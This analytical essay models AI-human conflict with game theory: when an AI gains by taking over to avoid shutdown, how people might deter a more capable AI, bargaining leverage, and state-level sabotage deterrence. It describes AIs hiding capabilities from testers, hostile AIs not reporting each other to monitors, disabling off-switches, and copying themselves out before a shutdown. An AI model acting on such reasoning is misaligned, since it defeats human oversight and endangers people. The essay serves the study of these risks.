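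A more serious objection is that trade could make the AI stronger. It could spend its earnings on computers, research or political influence until people's chance of winning a war fell from 0.6 to 0.1, as in the two-period example. People who foresaw this might attack while they still could. Salib and Goldstein reply that in their model war is practically certain without these rights, so granting the rights cannot make war more likely, though it could make a later war more harmful to humans. This reply depends on the assumption that war is otherwise nearly certain. They would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to buy weapons, and would deny them rights to privacy and reproduction. They accept that the arrangement fails once people have nothing left that an AI needs.

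### When takeover pays

Salib and Goldstein chose their game's payoffs to illustrate an argument. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), Denis Saklakov instead calculates what an AI could gain by removing the risk of shutdown. In his model, the AI earns a reward of 1 at each step while it is running, and at each step people shut it down for good with probability *p*. The AI values a reward one step later at a fraction *γ* (the discount factor) of what the same reward would be worth now.

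An AI that cooperates can expect a total discounted reward of 1/(1 − *γ*(1 − *p*)). An AI that takes over loses C and earns nothing in the first step, but then earns 1 at every step with no risk of shutdown, for a total of *γ*/(1 − *γ*) − C. With a discount factor *γ* of 0.99 and a shutdown risk *p* of 1% per step, cooperation is worth 50.25 and takeover is worth 99 − C. Takeover is therefore better whenever C is less than 48.75, or about 49 steps of reward.

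| Discount factor | Shutdown risk per step | Value of cooperating | Highest cost at which takeover pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.25 | 48.75 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5.26 | 3.74 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.33 | None, even if it is free |

The AI that cares most about the future will give up the most to protect it, even though its risk of shutdown is the lowest in the table. Male fig wasps fight because they have so little future to lose, whereas Saklakov's AI gains a long future by taking over. It risks nothing in the attempt because he assumes that a takeover always succeeds.

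That assumption makes a large difference. Suppose instead that a takeover succeeds with probability *s*, and that a failed attempt leaves the AI with nothing because people shut it down. Even if the AI loses no reward by making the attempt, the attempt is now worth only 99*s*, which exceeds 50.25 only when *s* is above about 51%. If the attempt uses up 10 steps of reward whether or not it succeeds, *s* must be above about 61%. A patient AI with a one-in-three chance of winning would therefore do better to cooperate, although under Saklakov's original calculation it would do better to attack.

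In this model, taking over makes the AI safer but gives it no extra resources. If control of the world's electricity and computers doubled its reward at each step, a successful takeover would be worth 198. An attempt that did not itself reduce the AI's reward would then be worthwhile with only about a 25% chance of success. Competition for resources can therefore make an AI accept much worse odds, even if its attitude to people stays the same.

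Saklakov also models an AI that is averse to harming people by giving it a very high cost of takeover, so it never attacks. LeCun wanted designers to add this penalty to Russell's coffee robot. With the figures in the table's first row, the penalty would have to bring the total cost of takeover above 48.75 to prevent an attack.

Saklakov then lets people respond. He concludes that no stable peace exists if the AI would lose nothing by taking over, because rational people would try to shut it down first. But neither side in his game can make an offer. If people could credibly promise to reduce the risk of shutdown from 1% to 0.1% per step, cooperation would be worth about 91 to the AI, and it would gain from even a certain takeover only if it lost less than about 8 steps by it. To keep that promise, people would have to give up most of their chances to switch off a system they did not fully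 trust.

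## Deterring an AI more capable than humans

Deterrence can stop an AI that would gain by attacking people if it makes the AI expect to lose more than it gains. The AI does not need to have emotions, care about people, or want anything they sell, but it must be able to foresee the consequences of an attack. In Saklakov's model, a high enough cost of takeover kept the AI peaceful, but Saklakov assumed that cost. To impose it in practice, people would have to threaten an AI more capable than themselves.

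### What makes a threat work

Suppose an AI would gain 20 from an attack and lose 100 if people punished it. If *q* is the chance of punishment, the AI does better to hold back when 100*q* is greater than 20. To deter it, people have to punish more than one attack in five, and the AI has to believe that they will.

Deterrence also requires people to treat an AI better if it doesn't attack. Let *r* be the chance that people inflict the same loss on an AI that has done nothing wrong. Holding back then reduces the AI's expected loss by only 100(*q* − *r*). If people delete 15% of well-behaved AIs, they have to punish more than 35% of attacks to deter an AI from attacking.

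Some animals keep the peace through threats they rarely carry out. Cant (2010), in *The role of threats in animal cooperation*, describes a small coral-dwelling goby that lives in groups where the largest fish breed and the rest queue in order of size. When Marion Wong and colleagues paired these gobies in a laboratory, the larger fish tolerated a much smaller companion but drove out one closer to its own size than the next fish in a natural queue would be. Such a companion was a threat, because the biggest subordinates often ended up evicting the dominant fish. In intact groups, subordinates stopped eating as they approached the size that would get them thrown out. Biologists rarely see evictions in the wild, probably because the fish keep themselves small enough to avoid them.

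The threat of eviction works on gobies because eviction is disastrous for a fish that cannot join another group, and because the dominant fish can easily see which subordinate has grown too large. Neither condition holds for banded mongooses. Cant, Hodge and colleagues (2010), in *Reproductive control via eviction (but not the threat of eviction)*, found that dominant females evict breeding subordinates in groups, but subordinates do not hold back from breeding to avoid eviction. Evicted females can often return, and dominants sometimes evict females that have not bred.

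The dominant goby is also the larger fish, whereas people would be the weaker side. But an animal can deter a rival without being able to beat it. In the ant *Dinoponera quadriceps*, the breeding female smears a challenger with a chemical, and other workers then hold the challenger down. Cleaner fish eat parasites off larger fish, called clients, but prefer to bite the clients, which can respond by swimming away. In the laboratory, cleaners learned to take the wrong item less often when experimenters responded by pulling away the plate of food. People might likewise rely on other AIs to restrain a dangerous one, or withdraw something that it needs.

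Cant also distinguishes threats that the threatener would want to carry out from those it would not. A kidnapper gains nothing by killing a hostage after the family refuses to pay, so the family may doubt the threat. Animals mostly make threats of the first kind, which are more believable. A goby that evicts a rival, for example, protects its own rank. A threat to switch off an AI if it attacks would usually be believable for the same reason. It would be less believable if hospitals and power grids ran on the same system, because people might then suffer more from switching it off than from giving in.

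There is little evidence from animals that threats prevent conflict. Cant found few clear cases of effective hidden threats, and the review *Resolving social conflict among females without overt aggression* notes that hardly any studies of social vertebrates have shown this conclusively. It is hard to show because a subordinate that obeys a threat looks just like one that never wanted to break the rule. Similarly, an AI that behaves well because people can shut it down would look just like one with no wish to attack, until people could no longer shut it down.

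### Odds against a stronger side

The strength of a threat to fight back depends on the chance of winning. Economists estimate that chance with a contest success function, a formula that converts each side's effort into its probability of winning. Hirshleifer (1989) compares two versions in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*. In the more common one, if an AI puts in effort A and people put in effort H, the AI wins with probability Aᵐ/(Aᵐ + Hᵐ). The exponent *m* measures decisiveness, or how strongly an advantage in effort affects the result.

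Suppose the AI gains G if it wins and loses L if it is beaten. It does better to hold back when L is greater than G × (A/H)ᵐ. The table gives the results when the AI puts in ten times as much effort as humans and would gain 20 by winning.

| Decisiveness (*m*) | AI's chance of winning | Loss needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76% | 63 |
| 1 | 91% | 200 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 20,000 |

In a very decisive contest, where the more capable side almost always wins, deterring the AI may require threatening it with a loss larger than everything it has. In that case, a threat that depends on defeating the AI cannot work, however angry or determined people are.

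Hirshleifer's other version bases the odds on the difference between the two sides' efforts instead of the ratio. It suits conflicts with hiding places, poor information and a victor who gets tired or distracted. A side that does not resist still keeps something, because the winner has to find and extract everything it wants. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first puts about 66 into the contest. The second puts in nothing and still gets about 7% of the prize. People who surrendered to an AI might keep whatever was not worth the trouble of taking, although an AI is less likely than an army to get tired.

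Weaker sides sometimes do better than their resources would suggest. In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) explains that they have a reason to put relatively more into fighting. Caruso, in *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict*, works through the basic model, in which each side divides its resources between production and fighting. The two sides' output is pooled and split in proportion to their fighting efforts (a decisiveness of 1). If one side starts with 60 and the other with 40, each puts 25 into fighting. They produce 50 between them and get 25 each. The poorer side has little output of its own to give up by fighting, and it gains a share of the richer side's.

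Incomes are equal in this model as long as the richer side has no more than three times the resources of the poorer. If the sides start with 90 and 10, the poorer side puts everything into fighting and gets 21.6, while the richer gets 46.8. But if decisiveness rises to 3, the poorer side gets only 6.9, less than it started with, and the richer gets 62.3.

The paradox is little comfort to people if an AI both has more resources and uses them better. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* analyse two nations fighting over an outside prize, again with a decisiveness of 1. When both fight equally well and have enough resources, each spends a quarter of the prize's value and nets a quarter, even if one is much richer. But if one side's effort is ten times as effective, it wins ten times in eleven and nets 83% of the prize's value, while the other side nets 0.8%.

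A much stronger side may even prefer fighting to a bargain. *Bargaining and Conflict with Up-front Investments* (Schaller and Skaperdas, 2019) shows that this can happen when both sides arm in advance to improve their position. If one is much stronger, the two sides spend less on arms when they expect to fight than when they expect to negotiate. Fearon's simpler bargaining model left out the expense of staying armed.

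*Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) argues that rivals can share resources for a long time without a ruler to keep order, but only if fighting is not too decisive and everyone's income stays above what they need to survive. An AI could survive a temporary loss of income by shutting down some of its copies, but people would still need food.

### How much leverage people would need

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models when an AI that doesn't care about people would leave them as well off as they were before AI. People's leverage in this model comes from the AI's dependence on what they supply, such as labour and chips, and from the damage they can do if bargaining fails. Mohseni measures both as fractions of what the AI could produce with all the world's resources and full human cooperation.

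Suppose that maximum output is 100, and the AI would lose 20 without human help and another 5 from the damage people could do. It can then expect 75 if bargaining fails. If it leaves people a share *x* of the resources, it produces 100(1 − *x*), so it will accept only shares below 25%. If people need 30% to be as well off as before, no agreement will satisfy both sides.

If the AI would lose 40 without human help, it can expect only 55 without an agreement, so it will accept any agreement that gives people less than 45%. People can then get the 30% they need. In general, an agreement requires that the share people need be smaller than what the AI would lose without their help plus the damage they can impose. The agreed share also has to be large enough to keep human workers and infrastructure going.

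Enough leverage makes a good agreement possible but does not guarantee it. In the second example, the AI would accept a deal that gave people 40%, but it would prefer one that gave them 10%. People would take the 10% if they expected even less from a breakdown. Cant describes the same problem in animals, where a strong partner does best to reduce a weaker partner's share until the weaker one has only just enough reason to stay. When Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of settings, the AI's dependence was high enough for a good agreement in 62% of them, but people got one from an uncaring AI in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not forecasts.

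A threat of fixed size also becomes weaker as the AI grows. Suppose an AI no longer needs people, but people can destroy 40 units of its output.

| AI's maximum output | Damage as a share of output | Most it would leave to people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

People who need 30% are safe in the first case but far from safe in the others, even though they can do just as much harm.

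Some threats grow with an AI's output. Bombing one data centre does limited damage, but a switch that stopped every copy of an AI would end all its output, however large that had become. The switch would therefore remain a strong deterrent for as long as it worked. That might not be long because, as the coffee robot example shows, an AI that could lose everything through a switch has a strong reason to disable it.

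Leverage also belongs to particular people rather than to humanity as a whole. If several groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another, and each ends up with no more than it would have had without a deal. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls the AI's essential inputs. That group stays as well off as before until the AI is 92% independent. Everyone else already needs the AI to care about them a great deal when it is 50% independent, mainly because Mohseni assumes they bargain from a weaker position and would lose more in a conflict.

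### Losing without a war

People could lose most of what they have without anyone attacking them. Suppose a hectare of farmland grows food worth $3,000 a year, while solar panels on the same land would power computing worth $30,000. Whoever runs the computers can afford ten times the farmer's rent. If computing replaces farming on enough land, food becomes expensive, and people without property may be unable to buy it. The diatom *Synedra* starved its competitor similarly, by taking up a resource both needed.

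The economics writer Noah Smith, whom Mohseni cites, thinks people could still have well-paid work even if AI is better at everything, because the supply of AI is limited. He makes an exception if energy can be turned into more computing, since it could then be profitable to starve people to run more machines. In a milder case, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, without any war against them.

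Deterrence is poorly suited to an AI that outbids people for land and electricity, because threatening to retaliate against an attack wouldn't stop it from buying them. To deter purchases, people would have to treat buying land as a hostile act, and few would shut down a system they relied on because of one more purchase. Reserving some land and electricity for people by law would be a better safeguard, as long as people could enforce the law. If they couldn't, they would have to rely on another AI to enforce it, or on limits built into the AI that was buying the resources.

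An AI that outbids people for land does not have to make them poorer, because those who own the land would collect the higher rent. Robin Hanson has argued that people could live on the income from their property. This depends on the AI continuing to respect their property after it no longer needs them, and it does little for people who own nothing. Mohseni similarly objects to Salib and Goldstein's plan to keep peace through trade, arguing that the gains from trading with people disappear as the AI stops needing them.

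### Hidden strength and competing AIs

Threats work best when both sides know how strong the other is, but the threat of a shutdown can give an AI a reason to hide its strength. Suppose people will halt any AI they know to be highly capable, continuing to run is worth 100 to the AI, and testers catch 70% of attempts to hide ability. An AI that hides its ability has a 30% chance of getting 100, or 30 on average, while an honest one gets nothing. Hiding is therefore worthwhile unless it has other disadvantages that outweigh the 30.

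Mohseni shows that friendly and hostile AIs both hide their abilities under these conditions, provided that highly capable AIs are rare enough for people to keep running the ones that look weak. An AI caught hiding its ability is therefore not necessarily hostile, but the hiding would make it hard for people to tell when an AI had become too strong for their threats to work. As with the mongooses, the cause is that good behaviour, here honesty, brings no better treatment. Mohseni recommends against basing the decision to halt an AI on capability alone.

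Competition among AIs creates another problem, because an AI that gives resources to people has less left to grow with. Suppose friendly AIs give people 30% of their resources and hostile ones give nothing. Monitors catch half of the hostile AIs and take away 50% of their resources. A hostile AI then loses 25% on average, less than the 30% a friendly one gives away, so hostile AIs spread. If monitors take 80% instead, the average loss is 40%, and hostile AIs die out. The penalty can be any loss, including a developer retiring the model, so the result fits Boudry and Friederich's comparison of AI development with breeding.

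Using AIs as monitors makes this less stable. If hostile AIs do not report each other, detection becomes less likely as they spread. With the same numbers and the 80% penalty, hostile AIs die out if they start below 25% of the population and take over if they start above it. People who relied on AIs to restrain other AIs, as the breeding ant relies on workers, would have to act before hostile AIs became common. Mohseni suggests choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

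### Why an AI might hold back anyway

All of this assumes that the AI always wants more resources. If its goal can be satisfied, a little concern for people may be enough to protect them. Mohseni measures that concern as a weight from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the AI cares only about its own goal and 1 that it cares only about people. Suppose the AI is fully independent and people need 30% of the resources. If each unit of resources is worth 100 to the AI's goal, on a scale where people's welfare before AI is worth 0.63, the weight has to be above about 0.98 to protect people. If each unit is worth only 1, a weight of about 0.32 can be enough. The exact figures depend on the scale, but an AI with modest wants would need much less concern for people to coexist with them.

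Giving an AI a limited goal may not be enough to limit what it wants. Bostrom pointed out that a machine told to make a million paperclips might keep using resources to check that it had counted correctly. Similarly, in Touchent's game, GPT-5.2 destroyed a rival it could already beat and said it did so to remove the remaining uncertainty.

People may also come to need a smaller share of resources. In Mohseni's main example, if AI makes resources *s* times as productive in human hands, people need only 1/*s* of them to live as well as before. Tenfold productivity reduces the necessary share to 10%. An uncaring AI still loses something by leaving them that 10%, so the smaller share alone gives it no reason to do so. But when people need less, a smaller threat can secure enough for them. If the AI's output is 10,000 units and people can destroy 40 of them, they can secure 0.4% of the resources,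 which is enough to live as well as before if resources have become more than 250 times as productive. Mohseni doubts that human needs can keep shrinking like this, because technology reduces the land, food and energy that people require only up to a point.

An AI might also find everything it wants somewhere people do not live, such as space. Matthew Barnett has argued that an AI that no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that people would then keep what they had before AI, even without leverage over it. This argument is strong for an AI with limited goals. But an AI that could always use more resources would want the Earth's as well, unless taking them required more effort than they were worth.

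In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans offers a different reason for restraint, which applies even to an AI with unlimited wants. He imagines a machine that wants only to make paperclips. It could make more by taking everyone's resources, but it lacks the power to do so. Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by building other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires one that specialises in power. The paperclip machine would then face the same problem as its human makers, because a more powerful AI with a different goal could take all its resources and leave it with no paperclips. It therefore does better not to build one. It can still build a research AI to improve its factories, because that AI would not have the power to take them over.

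The argument holds only if the paperclip machine is very unsure that it can control what it builds. Suppose the machine can make 100 paperclips by itself, or 10,000 if it builds a power-seeking AI that stays loyal. If disloyalty would leave it with nothing, building that AI is worthwhile as soon as the chance of loyalty exceeds 1%. A machine that was better than people at controlling its successors would have less reason to hold back from building them. Gans also accepts that the result fails if an AI can make itself more powerful while keeping its original goal, without building a separate agent.

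### Deterring governments and halting machines

People may find it easier to deter the builders of a dangerous AI than the AI itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence between states that they called mutual assured AI malfunction. If one country tried to gain control over the others by building a far superior AI, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on data centres. A government that expected this would have less reason to try.

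This threat has several advantages over one aimed at an AI. Governments have cities, economies and citizens to lose, and the strongest governments are closer to each other in power than people would be to a superhuman AI. The sabotage would also come before the AI was strong enough to resist. But because the threat is aimed at a government's plans, it would not deter an AI that already existed and had its own goals. It also requires rivals to know how advanced a project is, which is difficult if the developer or the AI hides its progress. And a country that was falling behind could attack too early, fearing that it might never catch up.

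The most direct threat a developer can make against an existing AI is to shut it down. Shutting down a valuable system is expensive, so the threat is more believable if the developer shows that it will bear the expense. But the developer can shut down only copies running on computers it controls, so an AI that expected a shutdown would have a reason to get a copy out before doing anything that might provoke one.
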